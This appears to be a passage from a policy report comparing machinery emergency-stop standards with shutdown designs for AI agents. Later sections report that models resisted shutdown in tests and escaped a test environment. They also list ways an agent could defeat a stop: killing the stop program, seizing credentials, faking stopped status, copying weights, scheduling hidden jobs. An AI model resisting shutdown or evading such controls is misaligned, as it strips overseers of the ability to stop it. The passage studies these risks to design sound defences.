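| ISO 13850 | The emergency stop function on any machine | One human action, priority over other functions, red on yellow, manual reset |
| IEC 60204-1 | Electrical equipment of machines | Stop categories, colours of controls |
| IEC 60947-5-5 | The electrical emergency stop device | Mechanical latch, contacts that the press itself forces apart |
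| ISO 13849-1 | Safety-related parts of control systems | Grades of reliability from a to e |

An annex to the European edition of ISO 13850 links the standard to the law. According to ISO, once the Official Journal of the European Union has cited the standard, a manufacturer who follows its binding clauses gains a presumption of conformity with the emergency stop requirement. The manufacturer does not have to make its own case that its button is "clearly visible".

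The presumption covers only what the standard covers. A similar annex in the current European edition of ISO 13849-1, ISO (2023), covers the emergency stop clause only for the specification of the function, so a manufacturer cannot rely on that standard alone. The annex in the 2015 edition of ISO 13850 also refers to the 2006 Directive. Anyone relying on it after the Machinery Regulation replaces that Directive in January 2027 should check which edition the Official Journal cites under the Regulation.

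The standards turn the requirement that controls be "clearly identifiable" into specific design rules. ISO 13850 makes the control red. But a button on a portable control panel stops working when someone unplugs the panel, and it still looks the same. The 2015 edition therefore requires a measure against confusing live buttons with dead ones, and one option is a button that lights up red only when it is live. *Use of illumination to differentiate between active and inactive emergency stop devices* (2019), a position paper from IFA, the research institute of Germany's accident insurers, concludes that the light is then a safety function itself. The worse fault is a dead button that lights up, because someone will press it and the machine will not stop. IFA therefore wants the machine to monitor for that fault as reliably as it performs the emergency stop. The light should also be as visible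 as an ordinary red button in direct sunlight, and the parts should last for 20 years.

### What the standards settle

Under ISO's definition, a single human action triggers an emergency stop, so the control cannot require confirmation or a key before the button works. The stop takes priority over other functions, but it must not impair other protection, such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people.

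Besides the familiar button, ISO's 2006 edition of the standard lists wires, ropes, bars and handles, as well as uncovered foot pedals for specific applications. A rope can run the whole length of a conveyor, so workers can reach it from anywhere along it. If people are likely to pull the rope along its length, a pull in either direction must trigger the stop. Every operator control station needs a device unless the risk assessment shows that it is unnecessary, and the assessment may show that more are needed elsewhere. Leuze, which makes safety components, advises against text labels and recommends the standard symbol where a label is necessary, which helps people who don't read the local language.

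The main requirement inside the device is "direct opening action". Pressing the button separates the electrical contacts through rigid parts rather than a spring, so the force of the hand can pull apart contacts that have stuck together. If the device is faulty, sending the stop command takes priority over holding it, so a broken latch should not prevent the machine from stopping.

Engineers sort stops into three categories. Category 0 cuts the power to the actuators at once, or disconnects them mechanically, with brakes if necessary. Category 1 keeps the power on for a controlled stop and then cuts it. Category 2 is a controlled stop that leaves the power on. The categories match the three kinds of stop in Annex III quite closely. The annex to ISO's standard on control systems assigns categories 0 and 1 to the normal stop and category 2 to the operational stop. ISO 13850 allows only categories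 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, and the risk assessment determines which one to use.

A category 0 stop is often slower than a category 1 stop. Under category 0, a heavy roller loses power immediately and coasts until friction stops it, whereas under category 1 its motor can brake it before the power is cut. But category 1 depends on the motor drive working properly while braking, which is a reason to choose category 0 for machines that stop quickly by themselves.

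### How reliable the stop must be

Because an emergency stop button can look right and still fail, ISO 13849-1 covers the whole path from the switch to the contactors, the heavy-duty switches that connect a motor to its supply. It gives each safety function a performance level (PL) based on the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. For an emergency stop, a dangerous failure is one that prevents the machine from stopping. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019) gives the bands below for the 2015 edition of the standard. The last column converts them into the average time between dangerous failures in continuous operation.

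| Performance level | Probability of dangerous failure per hour | Average years between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 to 11 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 |

To earn a grade, a system must have a low failure rate, and its designer must also deal with design mistakes, software errors and single events that disable two parts at once.

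The designer works out the required performance level of a safeguard from the severity of the possible injury, how often people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. On a paper-cutting guillotine, the operator reaches into the danger zone in every cycle, could lose a hand, and has almost no chance of pulling away. The light curtain and the other safety functions that protect against the blade therefore need performance level e.

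The emergency stop fits less neatly into this scheme. Hauke and colleagues point out that complementary protective measures, such as the emergency stop, do not by definition require a particular level. They still conclude that ISO 13849-1 applies, because people need the emergency stop most when a guard has failed or been bypassed. According to the safety consultants Bumpus and O'Donovan, every emergency stop must now reach at least PL c. This is two levels below the guillotine's light curtain, as one might expect for a backup. The guillotine's emergency stop can reach PL e anyway if its button has two channels, because it uses circuits that the safeguards already need.

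### A calculation for a button and a contactor

Suppose a machine starts and stops its motor once a minute, 16 hours a day, 240 days a year. Its contactor switches 240 × 16 × 60 = 230,400 times a year. A worker tests the emergency stop button once a week, or 52 times a year.

Manufacturers describe the durability of such parts with a figure called B10D, the number of operations by which 10% of the parts have failed dangerously. Where a manufacturer gives no figure, Hauke and colleagues list typical values of 100,000 for an emergency stop device and 1,300,000 for a contactor at its nominal load. The designer converts these into a mean time to dangerous failure, MTTFD:

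MTTFD = B10D / (0.1 × operations per year)

The 0.1 comes from the 10% in the definition. Dividing B10D by the operations per year gives the time T10D at which 10% of the parts have failed. If the parts failed at a constant rate λ, then 1 − exp(−λ × T10D) = 0.1, which makes λ about 0.1 / T10D. MTTFD is the inverse of that rate. For the two parts:

Button: 100,000 / (0.1 × 52) ≈ 19,200 years

Contactor: 1,300,000 / (0.1 × 230,400) ≈ 56 years

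In the simplest circuit, the stop fails if either part fails, so their failure rates add up. The button's rate of 1/19,200 per year adds almost nothing to the other part's 1/56. Dividing 1/56 by the 8,760 hours in a year gives a probability of dangerous failure of about 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, so the stop reaches PL c, the minimum.

The contactor determines the result because ordinary production uses it every minute, while the button is idle for most of the week, so a better button would not help. A lightly loaded contactor would, since its typical B10D of 20,000,000 gives about 870 years, but the standard doesn't credit all of them. Collier's *Update to BS EN ISO 13849-1, third edition 2015* reports that the 2015 edition raised the cap from 100 years to 2,500 only for Category 4, the most fault-tolerant circuit design. A single channel still counts as 100 years at most, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ failures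 per hour, which is just short of PL d. To improve the grade, the designer has to add a second channel. A button with one contact can reach only PL c, while one with two contacts can reach PL e if the rest of the circuit detects faults.

The assumption of a constant failure rate holds only until T10D, here 5.6 years, because worn contacts fail more and more often. The 56 years are therefore also not the contactor's expected life, and a machine with a life of 20 years would need three replacement contactors for the calculation to hold.

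These results are rough. The previous edition of the standard gave contactors a B10D of 2,000,000, which would have produced a result of 87 years. The newer edition uses a lower B10D because it counts about three-quarters of contactor failures as dangerous, instead of half. The 19,200 years for the button is even less reliable, since the formula gives a higher result the less often a part is used, yet contacts that carry a very low current and rarely move can stick together. Calculation cannot replace periodic testing, which designers should consider under ISO 13850 for equipment that people seldom operate.

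### Why manufacturers converged on one design

The red emergency stop button is older than the 1989 Directive, which to a large extent codified existing practice. The European electrical standards body CENELEC had already covered emergency stopping in a 1985 edition of EN 60204-1. The Directive required emergency stops without defining them, which makes sense only if engineers already knew what they were. EN 418 followed three and a half years later, and a committee can work that fast more easily when it is writing down something familiar.

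Under a voluntary standard, a manufacturer could leave the emergency stop off a cheap machine. The Directive took away that choice for most machines in every member state at once. We can't measure how many stops this added without a count of machines from before 1989. The law seems to have come before the standard on latching. In 1989 the Directive required the control to stay engaged, while ISO lists the mechanical latch among the significant changes of 2006. The earlier international edition may, however, have allowed other ways of holding the command.

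The presumption of conformity explains why manufacturers in Europe kept to the standard design, since anyone who departs from it has to show that the alternative meets the legal requirement. The incentive is stronger for machines in the categories listed in Part B of Annex I to the European Union's Machinery Regulation. A manufacturer can assess these without a notified body only if it builds them to harmonised standards or common specifications that are specific to the category and cover all the relevant requirements, so one that invents a new kind of stop may have to pay for an outside assessment. Compliance also has a commercial reward, because manufacturers can sell one design throughout the Union.

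The same button is common outside Europe, which European law cannot explain. Japan's standard JIS B 9703 follows ISO 13850, and its 2019 edition adopted the changes that ISO had made in 2015. The trade in ready-made parts also supports this uniformity. *Emergency stop*, a product page from the German manufacturer Pilz, lists buttons for worldwide use that meet ISO 13850 and IEC 60947-5-5, satisfy both European and American requirements, and suit applications up to PL e. Buying one costs a machine builder far less than designing and testing another. This trade depends on criteria that a component maker can test. Any competent factory can make a red button that latches and forces its contacts apart, but none could guarantee that the button will be "quickly accessible" on an unknown machine.

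Protective shrouds allow a partial test of these explanations, because ISO changed its standard in 2015 while the legal clause stayed the same. If designs followed only the law, the revision should not have affected them. According to IDEC, a Japanese switch maker, the standards did not permit shrouds on equipment such as machine tools and food machinery until the revision allowed them under certain conditions. IDEC probably overstates the change, since the 2006 edition already accepted measures to prevent accidental presses if they did not impair access. Still, its account suggests that manufacturers look to the standard for what they may build.

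Engineers probably invented the emergency stop first, then the law made it compulsory and testable standards made it uniform. For AI, the law and the standards may have to come before engineers have finished inventing an equivalent. AI companies can end a running job or revoke a user's access, but they have no common device that a legislator could name and expect every engineer to recognise.

### Standards for stopping AI

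As in machinery law, a high-risk AI system that conforms to a cited harmonised standard will be presumed to meet the AI Act's requirements, including human oversight, as far as the standard covers them. In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards by April 2025. They missed that date, and the Commission gave the delay as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Their draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-1, also covers logging and transparency. By contrast, EN 418 covered only one function and was ready just before the machinery duty took effect.

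ISO/IEC TS 8200, an international technical specification published in 2024, already addresses the controllability of automated AI systems. It describes what a controller needs, such as the ability to observe and change the system's state, and how control passes between the system and a person. ISO uses technical specifications for subjects that are not ready for a full international standard. The document can help a developer decide what to test, but it covers automated AI systems of every kind, so it provides a general framework rather than criteria for passing. Following it does not entitle a developer to the AI Act's presumption of conformity.

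The shutdown standards under the US AI Kill Switch Act would be voluntary. Europe's harmonised standards are voluntary too, but machine builders follow them largely because those who do are presumed to comply with the law. The American standards would carry more weight if Congress attached a similar presumption to the shutdown duty. A weak standard would then weaken the duty, so the presumption would be worth granting only for criteria that an auditor can test.

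Most of the requirements in ISO 13850 have a counterpart that an auditor could check on an AI service:

| Requirement for a machine | Possible test for an AI service |
|---|---|
| One human action starts the stop | One authorised person gives one command, with no second approval |
| The stop overrides all functions in all modes | The command works at peak load, during a software update and while an agent is in the middle of a task |
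| The machine stops without further intervention or new hazards | All outside actions end within a stated time, and no transaction remains half-finished |
| The stop lasts until a person resets it | Automatic attempts to start new jobs fail |
| The function reaches a minimum reliability | The service passes a stated number of trials, including some without warning |

The time limit needs a defined start and finish. It could run from the person's command to the system's last action outside the developer's servers, such as sending a message or changing a file. Ten seconds would have suited the July 2026 incident, because at their average pace OpenAI's models would usually have taken no more than one further action after the command. A system that trades shares or controls equipment would need a shorter limit, so a mandate should require developers to set the limit using a risk assessment and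 test their systems against it.

Reliability is harder to transfer because B10D measures wear, and software does not wear out. Software fails because of mistakes in its design or changes in the systems around it, which can appear suddenly. A count of successful trials is a better measure. If a stop failed once in every 100 attempts, the chance of 299 successes in a row would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. An auditor who sees 299 successes and no failures can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 1%. Weekly drills would take almost six years to produce 299 results. Automated trials on a copy of the service, at five minutes each, would take about 25 hours.

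The arithmetic holds only if the trials resemble real emergencies. A copy of the service may lack the connections that make the live one hard to stop, so the developer should also run some drills on the live service. The trials should include agents instructed to finish their task whatever happens, because a stop that works only on a cooperative agent may fail when someone needs it. A major update would also make the old results unreliable. A button maker can test a design once and sell it for years, whereas an AI developer would have to repeat the trials whenever it changed the model or the software that runs it.

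## Keeping the stop independent of the controls

Most factory machines run under a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and switches motors on and off. The cheapest emergency stop would be a button connected to a spare input on the PLC, with a line of code to switch the motor off. It would pass a simple test, but it would do nothing if the program froze with the motor running, which is one of the reasons somebody might need to press it.

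Under Annex III to the European Union's Machinery Regulation, neither a hardware fault nor a mistake in the control logic may lead to a hazardous situation, and nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once someone has given the command. The emergency stop therefore has to work even when the ordinary controller has failed.

### The classic stop circuit

Designers first did this with relays, switches that open and close when the current through a coil changes. The circuit below is based on a worked example by Hauke and colleagues.

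1. The button has two separate contacts, which are closed while the machine runs. A small current flows through each. Each contact and its wiring form one channel.
2. Pressing the button forces both contacts open and interrupts both currents.
3. Both channels lead to a monitoring relay, a module that only supervises safety circuits. If either current stops, the module cuts the supply to the coils of two contactors.
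4. Without current in their coils, the contactors spring open. They are in series on the motor's supply, so either of them can stop the motor alone.
5. Each contactor has a small extra contact, joined mechanically to its main contacts, that can close only when the main contacts are open. The module accepts a start command only if both extra contacts have closed.

The machine may run while current flows in this circuit and must stop when no current flows, so stopping needs no signal and no working computer.

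If a forklift cuts the cable to the button, the current in the broken channel stops and so does the machine, just as if someone had pressed the button. The machine will not restart until someone repairs the cable. The drawback of this design is that it sometimes interrupts production when nobody is in danger.

If the forklift only crushes the cable, the wires may touch and let the current bypass the button. The module in the example detects such faults. Many modules do this by sending a different signal through each channel, so a signal in the wrong channel reveals the damage.

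Contacts can also weld together when a large current heats them. The force of the hand pressing the button normally breaks a weld inside it, and if it does not, the other channel still stops the machine. If one contactor welds shut, the other stops the motor. The welded contactor keeps its extra contact open, so the module blocks the next start command, and the operator discovers the fault through a failed start rather than a failed stop.

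Hauke and colleagues describe a hydraulic press in which a conventional programmable logic controller (PLC) operates the valves and a separate safety module controls their power. The PLC can command movement, but the command takes effect only while the module keeps the power on. When someone opens the guard, the module cuts the power and springs close the valves, whatever the PLC's program is doing and even if it has crashed.

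The ordinary controller can still help stop the machine. In another example, a standard PLC reads the guard switches through separate contacts and can itself switch off the motor if it finds a fault, but it cannot override the safety module.

The module contributes the least to the probability of dangerous failure, even though everything passes through it. It tests itself, and its manufacturer puts this probability for the module at 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or about once in 50,000 years. The button contacts and the pair of contactors each contribute 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, almost 19 times as much. The total of 8.8 × 10⁻⁸ per hour is low enough for the highest performance level.

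These figures depend on someone using the circuit. The module checks the contactors only when the machine starts, about twice a month in the example, and a fault in the button may not show until someone presses it. Faults could build up in the meantime, so Hauke and colleagues assume that the factory makes sure someone presses every button at least once a year.

A different design uses one contactor and a circuit breaker that cuts the supply if the contactor fails to open. The breaker is idle unless something goes wrong, so it needs separate testing. The interval between tests should be no more than a hundredth of the breaker's mean time to dangerous failure, or about 2.7 years in the example given.

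### Failures that both channels share

Two channels are much better than one only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each channel fails to respond once in every 1,000 presses. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together once in a million presses. Now suppose that 2% of failures have a cause that disables both, such as water in the control cabinet. The probability that the stop fails is then:

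0.02 × 0.001 + (0.98 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000021

The stop would fail about 21 times in a million presses, and 20 of those failures would come from the shared cause. A third channel in the same cabinet would hardly help, because the water would reach it too.

ISO 13849-1 addresses shared causes of failure with a points system, in which a design needs at least 65 points out of 100. Separating the channels' wiring earns 15 points, protecting against excess voltage and similar stresses earns 15, protecting against environmental influences earns up to 35, and using different technologies in the two channels earns 20. The emergency stop circuit above scores 70 without any points for different technologies. Its two contactors can be identical because wear is unlikely to disable both at once, and the module will probably detect the first failure before the second happens.

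Software is different because two copies of a program contain the same mistakes, so both can fail at the same moment. *Categories for Safety-related Control Systems in Accordance with EN 954-1* (Kleinbreuer, Kreutzkampf and colleagues, 1999), a report from Germany's accident insurers, warns that measures for detecting faults during operation cannot prevent a mistake in both computers' software from causing a hazard. It also says that such mistakes, rather than broken parts, often cause safety devices with microprocessors to fail.

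A test can also fail along with the safety function it checks if the two share equipment. Kleinbreuer and colleagues therefore advised against putting both in one programmable logic controller (PLC), where a single fault could disable both the safety function and the test meant to detect the failure.

### How the standards admitted software

Standards bodies at first kept software out of category 0 emergency stops, which cut the power at once. They admitted it in stages:

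| Date | Standard | Position on software in a category 0 emergency stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | IEC 60204-1, fourth edition, and NFPA 79 in the United States | Excluded, because the stop must consist of hardwired electromechanical components |
| 1998–2000 | IEC 61508, first edition | Sets general rules for programmable safety systems in any industry |
| 2002 | NFPA 79 | Allowed as an exception, under conditions |
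| 2005 | IEC 60204-1, fifth edition | Allowed if the whole function is reliable enough |

The exclusion did not cover every kind of stop. According to *There's safety in machines* (2007), a retrospective in the American trade magazine Control Design, NFPA 79 already allowed software-based controllers for controlled stops.

The exclusion had a sound technical basis. A contactor should not close when there is no current in its coil. But an internal fault can make a switched-off transistor conduct, and Kleinbreuer and colleagues point out that this could set a machine in motion. Electronic parts are also more sensitive to cold and electromagnetic interference. Control Design's *Machine Safety Update* adds that ordinary PLCs had traditionally lacked strict enough control over program versions and who could edit them.

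But relay circuits were inconvenient on large machines. If a machine had 20 emergency stops wired in series, finding which one someone had pressed could take a long time. Changing the layout of a production line also meant rewiring its safety circuits. Manufacturers wanted a controller that could report which button someone had pressed and that engineers could reprogram.

IEC 61508, first published in parts between 1998 and 2000, provided a way to judge such a controller. It separates random hardware failures, which engineers can describe with probabilities, from systematic failures such as programming mistakes, which they mostly have to prevent through the way they work. It grades safety functions from safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to SIL 4 and requires more rigorous evidence at each higher level. Kleinbreuer and colleagues, working from a draft of the standard, matched SIL 3 to the most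 fault-tolerant machine controls and considered SIL 4 irrelevant to machinery.

The evidence for a safety controller includes:

- **Redundancy.** Typically, two processors handle the same inputs, and either can switch off the output.
- **Self-testing.** The controller checks its own memory and processors. It may also switch an output off for such a short time that the contactor does not react, to confirm that it still can.
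- **Restricted languages.** Programmers avoid error-prone features of a language. Engineers who adapt the controller to a particular machine mostly connect ready-made, tested blocks, including one for the emergency stop.
- **Independent assessment.** Someone other than the designers judges the result. As the level rises, this changes from an independent person to a separate department and then to an independent organisation.

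The 2002 edition of NFPA 79 shows how a standard can allow a new technology while keeping part of the old rule. Clause 9.2.5.4.1.4 still required a category 0 emergency stop to "have only hardwired electromechanical components", but it added an exception for electronic logic and communication networks. After any single failure, the system had to shut down in a safe state, stay off until someone repaired the fault, and not start unexpectedly after the repair. It had to give people the same level of protection as a hardwired system and follow an approved design standard. The controller also had to be "listed", which in the United States means that a recognised testing organisation has evaluated it for that use. Electromechanical components, such as contactors, still had to perform "the final removal of power".

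IEC went further in the fifth edition of IEC 60204-1, published in October 2005, which dropped the hardwired rule. It also had no separate clause on electronic equipment, whereas the fourth edition, from 1997, had one on programmable equipment. An amendment, IEC (2008), referred designers to ISO 13849 and to IEC 62061, the version of IEC 61508 for machinery. The standard now set requirements for how reliably the stop worked rather than for what it was made of. The sixth edition, from 2016, revised the requirements for emergency stops again, along with those for "safe torque off", in which a motor's electronic drive removes its turning force. CENELEC (2025) amended the European version, and IEC is working on a seventh edition.

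Standards also accepted data networks that carry safety messages. In 2001, ODVA, the trade association behind the factory network DeviceNet, described a safety protocol that would run on top of the ordinary network. In such protocols, the receiving device checks every message for errors, delays and wrong order. Safety messages can therefore share a cable with ordinary control messages without the device depending on the equipment in between to deliver them correctly.

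Control Design's *NFPA 79* (2003) found no surge in programmable safety systems in the United States a year after the standard permitted them. Many customers still specified hardwired circuits, and some necessary components had no listing. Tom Tomack, an engineering manager at a maker of packaging machines, preferred relays partly because nobody could change them from outside. Automation World's *The Latest on Emergency Stops* credits European manufacturers with pioneering the technology that the American standard accepted in 2002.

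### Separate, simple and verified

Independence once meant keeping software out of the stop, but later it meant using separate, simple, verified software. The standards still did not allow ordinary control code to perform the stop by itself, and putting the same stop instruction in a normal PLC would not have met the conditions in NFPA 79.

A safety controller can share equipment with the ordinary controls, but the two are still kept separate inside it. Joe Lazzara, then president of the safety equipment maker Scientific Technologies, argued in 2006 that newer networks made a separate safety PLC unnecessary. The Japanese industry association JEMA, in its guide to safety PLCs, calls for "complete separation" between the parts that perform safety functions and the rest, with dedicated programming tools. An engineer can then change the ordinary program without altering the safety program.

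Keeping the emergency stop program simple makes it possible to verify. It has few inputs and very few correct responses, so an assessor can work through the combinations. The program that runs the production line may have thousands of states, and engineers may change it every week. If the stop were part of that program, each of those changes could affect the stop.

Tomack was right to worry about outside changes, a risk that software brings and relay circuits hardly have. The Machinery Regulation requires the manufacturer to identify the software on which safety depends and protect it from accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must be able to show which safety software is installed, and it must collect evidence of any intervention in that software, legitimate or not. Where the circumstances and risks call for it, control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious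 attempts by third parties to create a hazard.

### What an AI system may share with its stop

A stop command inside the software that runs an AI agent is like an emergency stop button wired to a spare PLC input. It works in a demonstration but may fail together with the agent. A designer can look for such dependencies by listing everything the stop needs to work and everything the model can change. Anything on both lists is a possible shared cause of failure.

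| Shared resource | How the stop could fail | How to separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Host, the computer on which the agent works | The agent uses all its processing capacity or ends the stop program | Run the stop program on another computer that controls the host from outside |
| Credentials | The agent has an administrator's login and removes the operator's access | Give the stop its own accounts, which the agent cannot read or change |
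| Network | The agent's traffic blocks the stop command, or the agent changes the connection settings | Send the command over a separate management network |
| Operator interface | The screen relies on the agent's own reports and shows that it has stopped when it has not | Take the status from the host and the network equipment |
| Code the model wrote | The model made a mistake in the stop program, or changed it later | Have people write and review the stop program, and deny the model permission to edit it |

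Some dependencies are less obvious, such as a shared login service. A company might require the same login for the command that halts the agent's computer and the command that blocks its network connection. If the service fails, the company loses both commands, just as water in a cabinet disables both channels of a machine's stop.

The comparison with machinery is limited because a contactor that welds shut does not affect the one next to it, whereas an AI model could disable both stop channels. In tests, models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, and a model that disables one channel to finish its task has the same reason to disable the other. In the earlier calculation, 2% of failures affected both channels. If that share rose to 100%, the stop would fail once in 1,000 presses, and the second channel would add nothing. The points awarded for separate wiring and surge protection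 do not address this problem. The designer should assume that the model will try to reach both channels, and must make at least one inaccessible to it.

The Machinery Regulation's rule on malicious attempts is a useful starting point, but it refers to third parties. An AI stop mandate should also cover interference by the system the stop is meant to control.

### A separated arrangement for an AI agent

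Suppose a company runs a coding agent on its own servers. The agent works inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer without access to the controls of the physical one, and all the agent's outside connections pass through a gateway. A small stop program on a separate computer issues one-minute permits to the virtual machine and the gateway, and renews them until someone orders a stop.

An operator stops the agent with a single command at a console connected directly to the stop program. The program cancels both permits. The server then halts the virtual machine, and the gateway blocks its traffic. Either measure alone ends the agent's actions on outside systems, so the stop still works if one fails. The program then reads the processor load from the server and the traffic from the gateway. It reports that the agent has stopped only when both readings are zero, and it issues no new permits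 until then.

The permits correspond to the current through the button in the relay circuit, the server and the gateway to the two contactors, and their readings to the extra contacts. The readings are important because a message from the agent that it has stopped is very weak evidence that it has. For the same reason, the company should not use one administrator account to manage the server, the gateway and the stop program.

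The stop program can remain small because it only has to keep a list of agents, accept a command, withdraw permits and compare a few readings. None of these tasks requires a language model. A reviewer can read the whole program, and the company can record every change. An AI monitor could still be useful in the role that Hauke and colleagues give the ordinary PLC. It could order a stop but not cancel one that a person had ordered. A monitor built on the same model as the agent would be a poor choice, since it might miss the same things.

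If the stop program crashes, the permits expire and the agent stops even though nothing is wrong with the agent, just as a broken cable stops a working machine. A company that loses work this way several times may be tempted to issue permits that last for a month. It would do better to run a second copy of the stop program that takes over when the first fails, provided an operator's command reaches both.

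### Whether a simple layer can contain a capable system

Critics can object that a small, verified program cannot enclose an agent with broad access to the internet. The agent may find login details, rent computers or leave programs running on other people's systems. Nobody can list all these possibilities in advance, so a simple program cannot check for them. The program also depends on operating systems and virtual machine software that are too large to verify in the same way. The concern is more than theoretical, because OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026.

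The stop layer doesn't need to understand what the agent is doing. A contactor cuts power to a motor equally well whether the motor drives a lathe or a fan. Similarly, the layer only has to control the processors, credentials and network connections that the agent needs. A model cannot act without a computer to run it. If the layer controls every computer that runs the model, withdrawing those computers stops the model, however many outside systems it has reached.

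This answer works as long as that condition holds. In the July incident, halting the models would have stopped them, but not any independent program they might have left behind. If a model copies its weights to a computer elsewhere, the original developer's stop will not stop the copy, so the layer also has to control access to the weights.

The reply is weaker on the software underneath the layer. A flaw in the virtual machine software might let an agent take control of the server, though the gateway would still block the agent's connections unless it had the same flaw. NFPA 79's requirement for electromechanical parts at the last step suggests another precaution, a switch that cuts power to the servers and does not depend on their software. Cutting the power may also interrupt work unrelated to the agent.

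A mandate could require the developer to show an assessor that the stop works after any single component has failed, including the model, and that the model cannot obtain processors or copy its weights outside the layer's control. A developer whose agent can freely rent computers and create accounts could not show this, and would have to restrict the agent's access before relying on the stop.

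## Choosing what the stop cuts off

The emergency stop on an industrial robot usually cuts power to the motors but leaves the controller on, which keeps track of where the arm is. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, a normal stop likewise has to cut off only the actuators.

A robot arm injures people by moving, and the motor that moves it gets power through a few cables. An engineer can cut that power without knowing what the program was trying to do. This reasoning fails for hazards that don't depend on motion. A furnace stays hot after someone cuts its power, so an emergency stop gives much less protection against burns.

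### Safe torque off

Many machines control a motor's speed with a frequency inverter, an electronic unit that rapidly switches transistors on and off in a pattern that produces a rotating magnetic field in the motor. The field turns the shaft. A function called safe torque off blocks the pulses that switch the transistors. Without the pulses there is no rotating field, and the motor cannot drive anything. *Safe drive controls with frequency inverters* (Werner, Zilligen and colleagues, 2019) explains that a designer can also use a contactor on either side of the inverter.

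*Definitions*, part of a Schneider Electric manual, lists lower cost and faster response as advantages of safe torque off, because the design needs no external contactor. The machine also recovers more easily. After a contactor cuts the supply, the inverter must recharge before the motor can move again, which may cause delays.

Safe torque off does not make a machine safe to repair. Schneider Electric warns that mains voltage remains in the drive, so an electrician could get a shock from a machine that cannot move. Annex III therefore requires separate isolators that disconnect the machine from all its energy sources, and workers must be able to lock them if reconnection could endanger someone.

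### When cutting the power creates a danger

Cutting power to a motor leaves stored energy in the machine, so a raised load can fall or a heavy drum can keep spinning.

If a vertical robot axis loses power and its brake takes 0.2 seconds to grip, a load in free fall drops ½ × 9.81 × 0.2² ≈ 0.20 m, enough to crush a hand. Designers generally use brakes that springs close and electricity holds open, so a power failure applies them. But brakes wear, and oil can reduce their grip. DGUV's *Gravity-loaded axes* (2021), guidance from Germany's accident insurers, recommends a redundant means of holding the load where people have to work underneath it. If the design keeps their bodies out and only their arms reach in briefly, a single brake can be enough, provided it is tested automatically at least once a shift.

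DGUV also prefers a category 1 stop, because slowing the load with the motor reduces wear on the brake. It warns that a brake can pass a test at standstill and still take slightly longer than expected to stop a moving load.

A heavy spindle or drum often needs power to stop quickly, because its motor acts as the brake. Werner and colleagues give the example of a sugar centrifuge, whose drum weighs tons and can break loose if it becomes unbalanced. Letting the drum coast would be dangerous, but a faulty drive might speed it up instead of braking it. A controlled stop can brake for a set time and then cut the power, but a fault could go unnoticed until the time runs out. For the centrifuge, Werner and colleagues consider it essential to monitor the drum's speed during braking and cut the power as soon as the braking goes wrong.

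On a lathe, cutting all the power at once could open the clamp and throw out the spinning workpiece. Annex III does not allow a power failure to cause this. The designer has to keep the clamp closed while the spindle stops, either by keeping it powered or by using something that works without power, such as a spring or a valve that traps hydraulic pressure. Even when workers isolate a machine from its energy sources, Annex III lets certain circuits stay live to hold parts, protect information or light the interior, provided the manufacturer takes special steps to protect the operator.

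The protective movements that free a hand from powered rollers may also need power. If a machine could trap someone inside and the manufacturer cannot prevent it, Annex III requires a way to call for help. An alarm provided for this purpose would not work if the emergency stop cut its power along with that of the motors.

### What corresponds to an actuator in software

An AI agent affects the world through other systems, such as a bank that carries out its payment instruction, a mail server that sends its message, or a database that accepts its edit. The nearest equivalent of actuator power is therefore the permissions and connections that make those systems respond. Without them, the agent can keep computing, like a robot controller whose motors have no power.

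A chatbot can do harm through its output alone, for example by explaining how to make a weapon. In that case the stop has to cut the user's access to the model or stop the model itself.

The comparison with actuators has weaknesses. A motor needs continuous electricity to keep driving, but a bank needs only one instruction to make a payment and will complete it even if someone has since deleted the agent. Unlike a motor, an agent may also create a route that its designers did not plan, by copying a password or opening a new account.

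An operator or an authority can cut off an AI service at several layers. The times below are rough estimates, counted from when someone gives the command, for cases where the necessary control already exists.

| Layer | What stops | What may keep running | How fast | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | New output from the model | Jobs and payments it has already started | Seconds to minutes | Whoever runs the model |
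| User access | New requests from the blocked users | The model for everyone else, and tasks already under way | Seconds to minutes | The company offering the service |
| Credentials and tools | Actions on systems that refuse the agent | The model itself, and requests those systems have already accepted | Seconds, or until the credential expires | Whoever issues or checks the credential |
| Network connections | Traffic on the blocked routes | Work on the agent's own computer, and programs elsewhere | Seconds | The operator of the computer or network |
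| Scheduled jobs | Tasks that have not yet begun | Tasks in schedulers that nobody has checked | Seconds for each job, once someone finds it | The owner of each scheduler |
| Copies and backups | Replacements for the stopped version | Copies missing from the company's records | Minutes to days | The company and its cloud providers |
| Data-centre power | Every computer in the building | Copies in other buildings | Seconds to minutes | The data-centre operator |
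| Weights held by others | Only the copies whose holders act | All other copies | No common limit | Each holder |

*Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds*, an A-Team Insight article for the financial technology industry, points out that stopping an agent's inference does not stop any jobs it has already launched or any services it has already instructed.

Cutting off **user access** is a good response to a customer who misuses a model, because other customers can continue working. It is less useful against an agent that already has its instructions. Foreign customers are especially exposed to this kind of cutoff. The US government's order of June 2026 cut Britain off from Anthropic's latest models without warning, according to NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*.

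**Credentials and tools.** A credential is a password, key or digital token that shows a system who is making a request. Axios reports that Salesforce's Agent Kill Switch blocks the credentials an agent needs to achieve its goals. Blocking credentials is the closest match to cutting power to a machine's actuators, because it can end the agent's effects on other systems while leaving its records intact for investigators.

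Blocking an agent's network connections cuts off even tools that nobody has listed, as long as the agent's traffic has to pass through the block. But the block may also stop the messages the company needs to check or cancel unfinished work.

**Scheduled jobs.** An agent can write an ordinary program and set a timer to start it next week. The program will run without the model. The company can search its own schedulers for such jobs but may need its suppliers' help to search theirs.

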